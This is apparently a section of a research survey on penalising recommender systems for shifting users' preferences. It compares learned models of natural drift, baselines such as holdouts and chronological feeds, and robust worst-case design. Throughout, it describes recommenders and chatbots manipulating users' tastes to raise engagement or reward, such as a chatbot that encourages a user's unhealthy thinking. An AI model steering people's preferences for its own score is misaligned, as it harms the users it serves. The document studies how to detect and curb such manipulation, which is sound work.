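Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe the same confusion from the system's side. When an algorithm that keeps retraining gets better at predicting clicks, it may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed on their own, or the algorithm may have changed their behaviour in ways that raise its score. A designer who confuses these explanations will include part of the system's influence in the forecast of natural drift.

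### The learned model compared with the truth

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues makes it possible to check the learned model's errors directly. They trained long-term recommenders on the true dynamics, with and without the penalty, and evaluated each one once with the true preferences and once with the learned model's estimates. The table gives the engagement totals, and its bottom row gives the distance from natural drift, which is A minus C.

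| Measure | No penalty, true | No penalty, learned | With penalty, true | With penalty, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (A) | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial tastes (B) | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural-drift tastes (C) | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Reported total | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Distance (A − C) | 8.58 | 3.53 | 0.71 | 1.54 |

The learned model ranks the two recommenders correctly, as Carroll and colleagues emphasise. But it overrates the unpenalised one and underrates the penalised one, so the gap between their totals shrinks from 9.72 to 5.96. The standard errors are all below 0.1, so chance can't explain the change.

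The bottom row shows both errors that the derivation predicts. For the recommender that drove users towards more predictable tastes, the learned model's estimate of the distance is 3.53, while the true distance is 8.58, so a penalty based on the estimate would miss almost three fifths of the departure from natural drift. For the recommender that stayed close to natural drift, the estimate is 1.54, more than double the true distance of 0.71. In every row, the estimates for the two recommenders are closer together than the true distances, which would be expected if the model defaults to the typical user when clicks are ambiguous.

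Most of the error comes from the estimate of natural drift. The forecast understates the distance for the unpenalised recommender by 5.05 points, 3.14 from overrating C and 1.91 from underrating A. It overstates the distance for the penalised recommender by 0.83 points, of which C accounts for 0.69.

The correct ranking is also partly luck. With natural drift as the only baseline, the true figures put the penalised recommender ahead whenever λ exceeds about 0.28. The learned figures put it ahead at any λ above 0.08, but only because the model also underestimates the engagement that the unpenalised recommender earns. If a platform measured engagement accurately on live users and took only the distance from the model, λ would have to exceed 1.11, about four times the correct threshold, for the penalised recommender to come out ahead.

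Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely inside the learned model, as a designer without access to the true dynamics would have to do. The penalised recommender earned a true total of 15.52, slightly below the 16.05 of its counterpart trained on the true dynamics. The learned model's estimate was 15.15, so training had evidently not found a policy that looked good only because of the model's mistakes. This is encouraging, but these recommenders had little room to find such a policy because they could choose from only six types of slate, whereas a language model that can write anything to its user has far more.

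### A wrong assumption about how people choose

The designer also has to set β, which controls how consistently users pick their favourites in the conditional logit. Suppose a user sees two opposite items and picks the first one three times out of four. The user's taste lies about 57° from the first item if β is 1, and about 82° from it if β is 4. Both values fit these clicks equally well, so the designer would need choices from other slates to tell them apart.

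Carroll and colleagues tested a misspecified choice model by giving the learned model values of β that differed from the true ones across the range of tastes. Its predictions of users' next preferences remained close to those of a benchmark that knew the true dynamics, though larger errors in β made the results worse. The prediction error for clicks fell as the assumed choice model came closer to the true one. Because a real platform can observe clicks, its designers could use this error to compare choice models.

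The test measured how well the model predicted preferences and choices, but not whether a recommender trained with the resulting penalty still behaved well. Carroll and colleagues also note that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices. When they do, comparing predicted clicks with actual ones can't show which belief is correct. They did not find this to be a problem in their simulation, where a network that described tastes as a few smooth peaks on a circle recovered good estimates. They expect real users to have more complicated preferences that also depend on beliefs about the world, so a model might need much more data, and more varied data, to capture them.

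### Errors of fact and errors of standard

All of the errors above are *errors of fact*, in which the model is wrong about what would have happened or about what the system will do. A penalty can also go wrong through an *error of standard*, in which the model is right about both but natural drift is a poor standard for a particular person. This can happen because the system would change them for the better or because they would have changed for the worse on their own.

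| | The penalty is too low | The penalty is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Error of fact | Bob would have kept his original preferences, but the model predicts that he would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway. | A woman nearing retirement would have lost interest in career news, but the model predicts that she would have stayed interested. |
| Error of standard | Charlie would have sunk deeper into unhealthy ways of thinking, and a chatbot that encourages them matches the forecast. | A cook would have gone on disliking mushrooms, but wants to like them, and a recipe app can help. |

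The woman nearing retirement is changing in a common way. According to research that Kanwal and Tran cite, people give more weight to emotionally meaningful relationships as they grow older. A model with only a few months of her clicks may not forecast this change. The feed then improves its score by drawing her back to career news, even though it had only followed her changing interests.

Ashton and Franklin give the example of mushrooms, which one of them dislikes but wishes he liked, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. An app that gradually changed his mind would cause the entire shift, so even with a perfect forecast, the penalty would discourage the app from doing what he wants. Ashton and Franklin object to both of the 2022 designs for this reason and conclude that "causal analysis alone won't cut it".

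The Charlie example is adapted from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, in which a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences encourages the unhealthy thought patterns he endorses at first. In their version, he would have come to question those patterns, so a forecast that held his preferences fixed would be factually wrong. The table instead assumes that he would have got worse without the chatbot. A chatbot that leads him to the same preferences incurs no penalty and, by definition, causes no induced shift. Calling this missed manipulation would stretch the term, but the penalty still gives the chatbot no reason to help him.

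A defender of the penalty can say that its benefits justify blocking some good changes. The 2022 paper accepts that its cautious standard will penalise some policies that are in fact safe. This defence is reasonable in the mushroom case, where the person loses an improvement but is no worse off than without the app. It doesn't address Charlie's case, and it is even weaker for another character in the 2024 paper, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

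This character, also called Derek, longs to be a poet but won't pursue it without encouragement. If his AI assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate the life. Suppose the model correctly forecasts that he would have kept his ambition if left alone. His natural-drift preferences value the poet's life highly, while his actual preferences now give it a negative value. D is therefore negative, and subtracting it *raises* the assistant's score for making him miserable. Using the absolute gap, as in the running example, would at least penalise the assistant for changing his preferences.

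If a user complains that the system is holding them back, the designer can look at comparable people who don't use it. If those people have changed in the way the user wants to, the forecast was probably wrong, and better data or a better model might fix it. If they have stayed as they were, the forecast may have been right, and the designer has to decide whether this user should be free to depart from it.

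That decision can't come from the fitted model alone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single system that sometimes faces Bob's case and sometimes Diana's, with identical preferences, scores and transitions in both. If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, any objective that uses only those quantities will get one of them wrong, even with a perfect forecast. A fuller description might include whatever makes the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly depends on the description being incomplete, but they doubt that designers could learn everything relevant from people in practice, especially on a social media platform, where almost any choice of content influences somebody.

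## Choosing a baseline when users have already been influenced

To forecast natural drift, a designer would ideally study people no recommender has influenced, but an established platform has hardly any. Earlier recommenders helped form its users' tastes and habits, suggested many of the accounts they follow, and made some kinds of content more profitable to produce than others. A designer who fits a preference-dynamics model to these users' records will therefore count some of the old influence as natural drift.

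### What a platform's records show

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) study what happens when platforms train and test recommenders on behaviour that earlier recommenders influenced. They simulated communities of 100 users whose true preferences never changed. Each user weighed an item's appeal against its place in the list, so the tenth item had to appeal about six times as much as the first to be chosen. Users behaved more alike once a recommender ordered the list, and repeatedly retraining the recommender on its own results made them converge further. The convergence brought no corresponding benefit, and the users who converged most tended to benefit least from the platform.

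Someone who saw only the clicks could easily conclude that these users' tastes were converging. A preference-dynamics model fitted to the clicks might then forecast the same convergence for everyone. If a later recommender actually made people's tastes more alike, the change would match the forecast and the recommender would incur no penalty.

Testing the model on records held back from training may not expose the mistake. Chaney and colleagues point out that such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the records. Jadidinejad and colleagues checked this in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021), using a dataset in which users saw random items. They found a strong correlation between the recommender that had collected the feedback and any new model trained or evaluated on it. If the old recommender favoured popular items, for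 example, so did the records. A preference-dynamics model that passes such a test may only be good at predicting how people behave under the old recommender.

The choice of records also affects how a new recommender influences its users. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) compares how far recommendation algorithms move users from their initial preferences, using both synthetic and real datasets. The training data notably affected the results, especially for the more powerful algorithms. Some algorithms achieved a high click-through rate by getting users to choose more items they had not initially favoured.

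### How yearly refitting raises the forecast

Contamination can also accumulate. Suppose people's interest in a topic naturally rises by 4 points a year, and the designer starts with a correct forecast. The rules let the system exceed the forecast by 2 points a year, and the system uses the whole allowance. At the end of each year, the designer refits the model to what users did.

| Year | Forecast rise | Actual rise | Part caused by the system | Total caused so far |
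|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 30 |

After the fifth refit, the forecast is 14 points a year, and interest has risen by 50 points when it would naturally have risen by 20. An auditor who checked each year against that year's forecast would find nothing wrong, because the system never exceeded its tolerance of 2 points. After *n* refits, the forecast is 4 + 2*n* points a year and the system has added *n*(*n* + 1) points in total. If the designer had kept the original forecast, the system could have added only 2*n* points, or 10 over the five years.

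The inflated forecast also changes which policy the platform would choose in the running example. Policy B, which raises interest by 6 points, wins with the original forecast of 4. With a forecast of 14, B scores 3 and loses to policy A, which raises interest by 20 points and scores 7. B is still only 2 points from true natural drift, but the platform now penalises it as if it held users back.

Repeated refitting can also lower the forecast. If true drift is 18 points a year and the system keeps users 2 points short of each new forecast, five refits bring the forecast down to 8. The penalty will then discourage most of the change that would have happened anyway.

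Both ratchets depend on the designer treating all observed change as natural. A model that correctly separated out the system's contribution each year would keep forecasting 4 points, but it would need data from people the system had influenced less.

### Models of preference amplification

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar feedback loop. Its recommender estimates the probability that a user will like each item, then updates that estimate from the user's reactions. The paper assumes that exposure reinforces taste, so the user's real liking is always somewhat more extreme than the current estimate. A moderately impressionable user might have a 79% chance of liking an item when the recommender's estimate is 62%. When the recommender raises its estimate, the user's real chance of liking the item rises further.

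Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every dimension of taste, this process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences. That point is unstable, and from any other start the estimated preferences grow stronger at every step. They then ran simulations starting with the 50 most active raters in a film dataset and the 50 most active in a song dataset. Over time, the simulated users became almost certain either to like or to dislike each item. The effect was smaller when the recommender updated more slowly.

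The result depends on the assumption that exposure strengthens a preference. However, *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites evidence that users tire quickly of very similar recommendations. In a model of boredom, exposure would weaken a preference, so a designer can't tell from the theory alone whether the records exaggerate or understate a person's natural interest in a topic.

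Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users whose video views over a week had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of these users, the recommender multiplied the score of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the ordinary recommender. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

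The experiment didn't measure anyone's preferences, and demoting a video reduces how often people see it whether or not their tastes change. But the rise in interactions suggests that the earlier feed had shown these users more of the content than suited them. If so, their viewing records were a poor guide to what they would choose from a different feed.

### Six candidate baselines

A designer can try several ways to avoid relying on the ordinary records. None of the resulting baselines is free of past influence, and they tend to produce different errors.

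| Baseline | What it measures | Past influence that remains | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommender | Change on a random selection of the platform's content | Current tastes and the stock of content | Missed manipulation, if random content polarises people |
| Chronological feed | Change without algorithmic ranking | Current tastes and followed accounts | Missed manipulation |
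| Long-term holdout group | Change without the recommender, among people who still use the platform | Influence from before the holdout began, and influence that arrives through other people | Missed manipulation, especially if the holdout began late |
| Deactivated users | Change without the platform | Tastes and habits acquired earlier | Blocked legitimate change |
| Preferences frozen at sign-up | Distance from the tastes people had when they joined | Influence of other platforms | Blocked legitimate change, more of it each year |
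| Stationary preferences | Distance from the tastes people had on a chosen date | Everything before that date | Blocked legitimate change |

### Random recommendations can move people too

Carroll and colleagues regard their random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. One reason to doubt the approximation is that users in the 2022 simulation adapted their tastes to the slates they expected to see, so their "natural" drift was partly a reaction to the random feed.

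Dean and Morgenstern use a model in which this reaction can be extreme. An arrow of length 1, *p*, represents the user's preferences, and another, *q*, represents the item. After each recommendation the user's preferences point in the direction of

p + η (p·q) q

where η sets how impressionable the user is. The dot product p·q is positive if the user likes the item, which draws the user towards it, and negative if the user dislikes it, which drives the user away. Dean and Morgenstern took this model from earlier work by Hązła and colleagues, who had shown that even uniformly random content almost certainly polarises a population in the long run.

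A user whose taste lies halfway between two items 100° apart mildly likes both at first. If each item is shown at random half the time, whichever appears more often early on moves the user's taste towards it and away from the other, and the user typically ends up liking one and disliking the other. If the items are only 60° apart, the user's taste tends to stay between them. The effect of random content therefore depends on which items are available on the platform, and earlier recommenders helped determine that by rewarding the producers of those items.

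On a platform with sharply divided political content, the random baseline could predict a good deal of polarisation, and a recommender that polarised its users to the same degree would receive no penalty. For specialised interests, the baseline tends to predict too little change. Someone who has begun to learn about jazz will rarely find the next suitable record in a random selection, so the baseline may underestimate how far their interest would have developed if they had been free to search for themselves.

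### Followed accounts in a chronological feed

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Using it as a baseline can leave in the influence of past recommendations, because people often follow accounts after an algorithm shows them a post. It seems a natural choice because the feed itself involves no ranking algorithm and platforms can easily provide it.

In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues measured how much difference the choice of baseline makes. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random, so they could test both switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and switching it off for people who were used to it.

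The effects were asymmetric. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed the index by 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One of the questions was about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed on it called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, the figures were 23.4% for those who stayed and 22.4% for those who switched.

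The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. People newly exposed to the algorithm began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. When Gauthier and colleagues compared participants' *chronological* feeds at the end of the study, they found that seven weeks of the algorithm had raised the share of posts from conservative accounts by 9 percentage points, or 60%, although the estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points). Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on their chronological feeds.

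A designer who used the chronological feed as the baseline would count accounts the algorithm had introduced as part of the user's natural environment. On X in 2023, this baseline would have leaned in the same direction as the algorithm, making the designer more likely to miss manipulation.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people compared. No participant went through both switches, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more often college-educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they accept that the groups may differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. Compliance with the assigned feed was also incomplete, at about 89% among participants whose browser the researchers could check and 85% by participants' own account.

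The null result from switching off Meta's algorithm during the 2020 American election fits the explanation based on followed accounts but doesn't prove it. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a study which found that Twitter's feed algorithm already prioritised right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. That is evidence about what a recommender promotes, but a designer would still need to find out whether the promotion changed anyone's opinions.

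### Holdouts and people who leave

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group that the platform keeps off the recommender for a long time. Random assignment makes the group comparable with everyone else at the start, so the difference that develops between them estimates the induced shift. The change within the holdout estimates natural drift.

The starting date of a holdout is critical, because a holdout that starts late measures what happens when the recommender stops, which may differ greatly from what would have happened if it had never started. The half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off was in effect a seven-week holdout of people who had already used it. Anyone who relied on that half alone would have concluded that the algorithm had almost no effect on political attitudes.

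The recommender would have some influence even on a holdout that began on the first day. Members of the holdout talk to people who use the recommender, they follow some of the same accounts, and they see posts that creators designed for the algorithm to promote. The forecast of natural drift therefore includes some of the recommender's influence, and the penalty will be somewhat too small. Holdout members who find the platform worse without a recommender may also leave, and those who stay may not be typical users.

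Holdouts also have to be fairly large. Suppose the yearly change in people's interest has a standard deviation of 20 points. A holdout of 400 people would estimate the average natural drift to within about 2 points either way, which is the whole of the tolerance in the ratchet example. To narrow the margin to 1 point, the platform would need 1,600 people, and it would need as many again for each further group of users that requires its own forecast. (It would also have to justify withholding a service from them, or giving it to the others, which is an ethical question for a later section.)

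In deactivation experiments, researchers ask people to leave the platform entirely for a time. Gauthier and colleagues report two such experiments on Facebook. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation. During the 2020 election it reduced participants' self-reported net votes for Trump, but this effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. These results may differ from the null result of switching off Meta's algorithm because people keep seeing persuasive accounts as long as they stay on the platform.

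Deactivation removes too much to be a good baseline for a recommender, though. People who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends, local groups and a source of news, and they fill the time with something else. If someone becomes interested in gardening through a neighbourhood group, comparing them with deactivated users would count that interest as the platform's influence, and a penalty based on the comparison would discourage the recommender from supporting the interest. People who leave also don't return to the tastes they had before they joined. Deactivation measures how people who have already been influenced change once they are away, which mixes recovery from the old influence with ordinary drift.

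### Freezing preferences at sign-up

A designer can avoid forecasting by comparing users' preferences with those they had when they joined. Carroll and colleagues describe this baseline as very crude. Its advantage is that the platform's own recommender had little or no opportunity to influence it. However, if someone joins at 30 after years on a competitor's service, the baseline includes any changes the competitor caused in their preferences.

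The frozen baseline becomes less suitable over time. If a user's interest naturally rises by 4 points a year, after five years it will be 20 points from the baseline even if the system has had no influence. At the running example's penalty strength of 0.5 per point, this natural drift would incur a penalty of 10, as much as the entire task value of policy A. The system could reduce the penalty only by drawing the user back towards their interests from five years ago.

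The designer also has to learn a new user's preferences, usually by showing them things. Dean and Morgenstern prove that this is possible in principle even if the recommendations change those preferences. The recommendations have to cover every dimension of taste, and the designer needs exact ratings and must know how each recommendation changes preferences. Under those conditions, the designer can use the ratings to distinguish the user's starting preferences from similar ones. They leave noisy ratings to future work.

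### Keeping preferences stationary

Dean and Morgenstern go beyond a frozen baseline by making unchanged preferences the recommender's goal. Its reward at each step is the dot product of the user's current and initial preferences, which is highest when the two are identical. They chose this goal because, in their model, maximising how much users like what they see is almost trivial. The recommender can repeatedly show a mildly appealing item until the user loves it. With η at 0.1, a user whose taste starts 60° from the item is within 34° after ten recommendations and within 15° after twenty. Users who start with different tastes near the same item all end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

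The recommender also can't keep a user's preferences stationary by always showing the item closest to them. Repeating an item pulls the user's taste towards it unless the two already match exactly. Dean and Morgenstern instead mix items whose pulls cancel out. Suppose the user's taste lies between two items, 20° from one and 40° from the other. The recommender can hold it roughly in place by choosing at random and showing the closer item about 60% of the time. The method works if the platform has suitable items on all sides of the user's taste and if recommendations affect the user less as time passes. The shortfall in reward then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, rather than in direct proportion as it does when the recommender repeats the closest item.

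In the model, only recommendations change preferences. A user who receives none keeps the same preferences, so stationary preferences and natural drift are the same thing. Dean and Morgenstern suggest adding internal changes as future work. With those changes, the two standards would differ. If a user would naturally gain 4 points of interest a year, a recommender whose objective rewards stationarity has to find content that cancels that gain. It would then be steering the user in order to avoid being counted as influencing them. Carroll and colleagues say that they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also identifies significant drawbacks in earlier work that equates manipulation with any significant change in preference.

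Stationarity may still be reasonable over a short period, such as the few weeks before an election, when most tastes change little on their own and the designer has particular reason to fear influence. Even then, it would preserve whatever views users held at the start, including any the platform had given them.

### What designers can repair

The most useful step is to set up a holdout before the recommender launches and fit the forecast to that group alone. Adding the holdout to the rest of the training data helps much less. In the ratchet example, if one person in ten in the data came from the holdout, the forecast would still reach about 11.4 after five refits, instead of 14. If the forecast were fitted to the holdout alone, it would stay at 4, apart from sampling error and any influence that reached the group through other people.

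A platform that is too old for such a holdout can still collect data under varied policies. Suppose it randomly assigns people to feeds in which a topic fills either 10% or 20% of the places, and interest rises by 5 points in the first group and 6 in the second. A straight line through the two results suggests a rise of 4 points with no exposure. Random assignment is essential because otherwise people who were already growing more interested would tend to see more of the topic. The estimate also assumes that each increase in exposure has the same effect. If the first few posts have the most effect, the estimate of natural drift will be too high, and the platform will be more likely to miss manipulation. The X experiment suggests that the first exposure can matter much more than later changes in the feed.

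Designers can also date each baseline and keep the old versions. When they refit the model, they can report how far the new forecast departs from the original and ask for a reason. In the ratchet example, comparing the two forecasts would make the jump from 4 to 14 obvious. Designers should also set a tolerance for the total shift since the original date, because even a fixed forecast would let the system add 2 points every year.

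A dated forecast can become wrong for reasons unrelated to the system. An election or a war may make people's interest in politics naturally rise by 9 points a year instead of 4, and a designer who didn't update the forecast would penalise the system for following that change. If interest in the holdout group has also risen by 9 points, the forecast needs to change. If it has risen by only 4, the system probably caused the other 5 points of the rise among its users.

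Few people outside the companies can do any of this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, so external researchers find it difficult or impossible to get access. Gauthier and colleagues could do their study without X's cooperation only because X let its users choose between two feeds in 2023. Even then, X could have changed its algorithm during the study without their knowledge.

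### What they cannot repair

Ashton and Franklin mention a result by Everitt and colleagues that a recommender loses its incentive to manipulate people if it serves them according to the preferences they would have had without ever using it. For someone who has used the platform for ten years, nobody has a record of those preferences, and no later experiment can recover them.

Strong influence also erases evidence of what users originally preferred. Suppose two users in Dean and Morgenstern's model start with preferences 30° and 60° from the same item. After fifty recommendations of that item, with η = 0.1, both are within 1° of it and they differ by little more than half a degree. A designer with perfect measurements and a perfect model could still calculate where each user began, but one relying on ordinary clicks could not tell the two users apart.

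Recommenders have also changed the world around their users. Musicians may have shortened their songs' introductions to suit a streaming service, and newspapers may have changed their headlines to suit a feed. Someone who has never used a recommender still chooses from this content and hears about it from friends. For such a person, natural drift can only mean drift in a world that recommenders have already changed, so the designer has to decide which of those changes to accept as part of the baseline.

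Two careful designers could make that decision differently, or choose different baselines from the table, and get very different forecasts for the same user. More data from the platform might not bring their forecasts closer together, and they would still have to train the system before anyone could tell which forecast was better.

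## Penalising against the worst plausible model

A designer who can't tell which of several forecasts is right doesn't have to pick one. The designer can keep every preference-dynamics model that seems plausible, score each policy under all of them, and adopt the policy whose lowest score is highest. The collection of plausible models is the *ambiguity set*, and choosing by the lowest score is *worst-case design*. If 𝓜 is the ambiguity set, the designer looks for the policy π that maximises

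min over M ∈ 𝓜 of [V(π, M) − λ · D(π, M)]

V and D are still the task value and the departure from natural drift, but both are now as model M predicts them.

Researchers study such problems as *robust Markov decision processes*, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain but belong to a known set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published separately in 2005. Nobody appears to have published a penalty on preference shifts based on this idea, so applying it to preferences is an untested extension of the theory. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues allow for a family of safe shifts, but they penalise the average distance from that family, so a reassuring forecast can offset an alarming one.

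### Three forecasts for the same users

Suppose the designer in the running example thinks users' interest would naturally rise by 4, 10 or 18 points. Policy A still raises it by 20 and policy B by 6, and each point of departure from natural drift still lowers the score by half a point.

| Policy | Score if drift is 4 | Score if drift is 10 | Score if drift is 18 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
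| A | 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Inaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Worst-case design leads to inaction, which scores 3 points less than B if the true drift is 4 and 6 points less than A if it is 18.

A does worst when natural drift is small and B when it is large, so the designer can't get the same protection by using only the lowest forecast. If the designer used only the forecast of 4, B would win, but it would score only 1 if the true drift were 18. Inaction wins because its penalty is zero under every model, which gives it an advantage whenever the ambiguity set is wide.

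The designer can do better than inaction without knowing the drift exactly, because B beats inaction as long as every plausible drift is below 14. A holdout of 400 people would estimate the drift to within about 2 points, which might narrow the plausible range to between 2 and 6. B's lowest score would then be 5 and A's 1. If the evidence instead ruled out any drift of 6 or less and left 18 possible, A would win.

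The platform could also choose at random, assigning 5 users in 12 to A and the other 7 to B. The average score would then be about 4.3 if the drift is 4 or 18, and 5 if it is 10. Even the lowest average is higher than the 3 that inaction guarantees. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an example in which no fixed choice of action guarantees any improvement over the existing policy, but choosing between two actions with equal probability does. When the actions influence preferences, though, a good average can include objectionable treatment of some users. If the true drift is 4, the platform pushes 5 users in 12 about 16 points beyond where they would have gone, and the good result for the others doesn't help them.

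### Deciding which models are plausible

If the main problem is a shortage of data, the designer can build the ambiguity set from confidence intervals. In the usual method, described in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the designer estimates each transition probability from the records and accepts every model within some margin of the estimates. The margin can be wider for transitions with few observations. If 40 out of 100 users who tried a new kind of video came back for more, the 95% interval for the probability of coming back is about 30% to 50%. With 4,000 out of 10,000 users, it is 39% to 41%.

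If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the chosen policy has at least a 95% chance of scoring no lower than its worst-case score. The worst-case score is the policy's lowest score under any model in the set, so the true score can't be lower when the set contains the true model.

Another method keeps every model that makes the recorded behaviour almost as probable as the best-fitting model does. For a single unknown number, keeping models that make the records at least about a seventh as probable as the best-fitting model does gives roughly the usual 95% interval. According to *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Nilim and El Ghaoui used likelihood regions of this kind and also built sets that use prior information or limit a measure of distance between probability distributions.

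More records won't help if the people who saw a topic often were already becoming interested in it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, address the same problem in public programmes, where people who sign up for job training may be more motivated than those who don't. They set a limit, Λ, on how far a hidden trait can raise or lower someone's odds of taking part. With Λ at 2, a person whose records suggest an even chance of signing up may really have a chance anywhere from one third to two thirds. To choose Λ, they leave out each recorded trait in turn and see how much the estimated odds change, assuming that hidden traits matter about as much as recorded ones. A platform could do the same for users' exposure to a topic.

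Uncertainty about which psychological theory is right is harder to express as a margin around an estimate. A tight confidence region around the best model in which exposure strengthens a taste won't include any model in which exposure causes boredom, no matter how many users the platform has data on. To cover both possibilities, the designer would have to fit models of each kind and keep all those that predict behaviour reasonably well.

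### Solving the problem state by state

The running example has only three policies, so the designer can check each one. A real system passes through many states and has far too many possible policies for that. *Dynamic programming* avoids the search by giving each state a value, which combines the reward available now with the values of the states that might come next. The robust version uses the least favourable of the plausible transition probabilities:

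v(s) = maxₐ min over p ∈ P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

P(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state after action *a* in state *s*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every state a provisional value.
2. For each state and action, find the plausible probabilities that produce the lowest value.
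3. Choose the action whose lowest value is highest, and make that the state's new value.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

For example, suppose a user's future is worth 80 if their tastes stay as they are and 50 if a video changes them, and the chance of a change is between 20% and 60%. The calculation uses 60%, which gives an expected future value of 62, whereas 20% would give 74. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, with proving that the process can settle at only one set of values.

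The method relies on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the worst transition probabilities can be picked independently at each state. Grand-Clément explains why this helps by comparing worst-case design to a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst model. If the opponent can choose separately at each state, the opponent's task is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

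Without rectangularity, even finding the lowest score of a single fixed policy can be *NP-hard*, which means no fast method is known and most experts doubt that one exists. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credit this result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

### How rectangularity adds pessimism

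Rectangularity lets the opponent combine parts of different theories into a person that none of them describes. Suppose one theory predicts that a newcomer's interest in a topic will naturally rise by 14 points in the first year and 4 in the second, while another predicts 4 points and then 14. Under either theory, interest rises by 18 points over two years, so a policy that also raises it by 18 leaves users where they would have been anyway. But if the opponent can choose one theory for newcomers and another for established users, the natural rise could be as low as 8 points or as high as 28. The harmless policy could then appear to leave users 10 points away from where they would have been, and lose 5 points from its score.

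Models of preference change are especially likely to have this problem because they often use one number, such as Dean and Morgenstern's η for impressionability, to describe how a person reacts in every state. A rectangular set would allow the same person to be highly impressionable when they mildly like jazz and almost immovable when they like it a little more.

The strictest form of rectangularity also lets the opponent choose separately for each action. The opponent could then decide how a user reacts to a video without regard to how the same user would change if left alone. A looser form, s-rectangularity, makes the opponent choose for all the actions in a state together. It keeps much of the convenience, although the best policy may have to randomise between actions.

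*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes rectangular sets as quite conservative and proposes making all the transition probabilities depend on a small number of underlying factors. For a recommender, the factors might be how strongly repetition reinforces a taste and how quickly boredom sets in. The designer would be uncertain about the factors, but each possible user would be consistent from one state to the next.

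### Comparing the two paths under one model

Robust decision theory usually considers only the path the system will actually follow. A penalty on preference change also requires predicting how the user's preferences would have changed without the system, and the same model has to make both predictions. Otherwise the penalty can count differences between the two models as the system's influence.

Suppose the designer's software searches for the worst model of what happens to the user and, separately, for the worst forecast of natural drift. For inaction, it could combine a model in which interest rises by 4 points with a forecast that it would naturally rise by 18. Inaction would then appear to leave interest 14 points away from its natural level, and its score would fall from 3 to −4. The lowest scores of A and B would stay at 2 and 1, because the example treats their effects on users as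 known. The designer's extra caution would therefore make the platform choose A, the option that moves people furthest.

Petrik and colleagues analyse the same mistake in a different setting. A company wants to replace its current policy only if the new one is sure to do at least as well. The standard test compares the new policy's lowest score under any plausible model with the current policy's highest. If the models differ enough, even the current policy fails when compared with itself. The researchers instead compare the two policies under each model and look for the largest improvement that holds under all of them. If the true model is among them, the policy they choose can't do worse than the current one.

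This comparison is harder to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even with rectangular sets, because a single model has to govern two processes at once. It becomes manageable if the designer knows exactly what happens under the existing policy, so they assume this in their practical algorithm. They justify the assumption by noting that a company's data often comes from running its existing policy.

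A preference penalty uses inaction as its comparison, so the designer would need a holdout group to make the same assumption credible. The forecast fitted to that group could then serve as a fixed path, leaving only the system's own effect uncertain. However, the calculation would no longer protect users against errors in the forecast.

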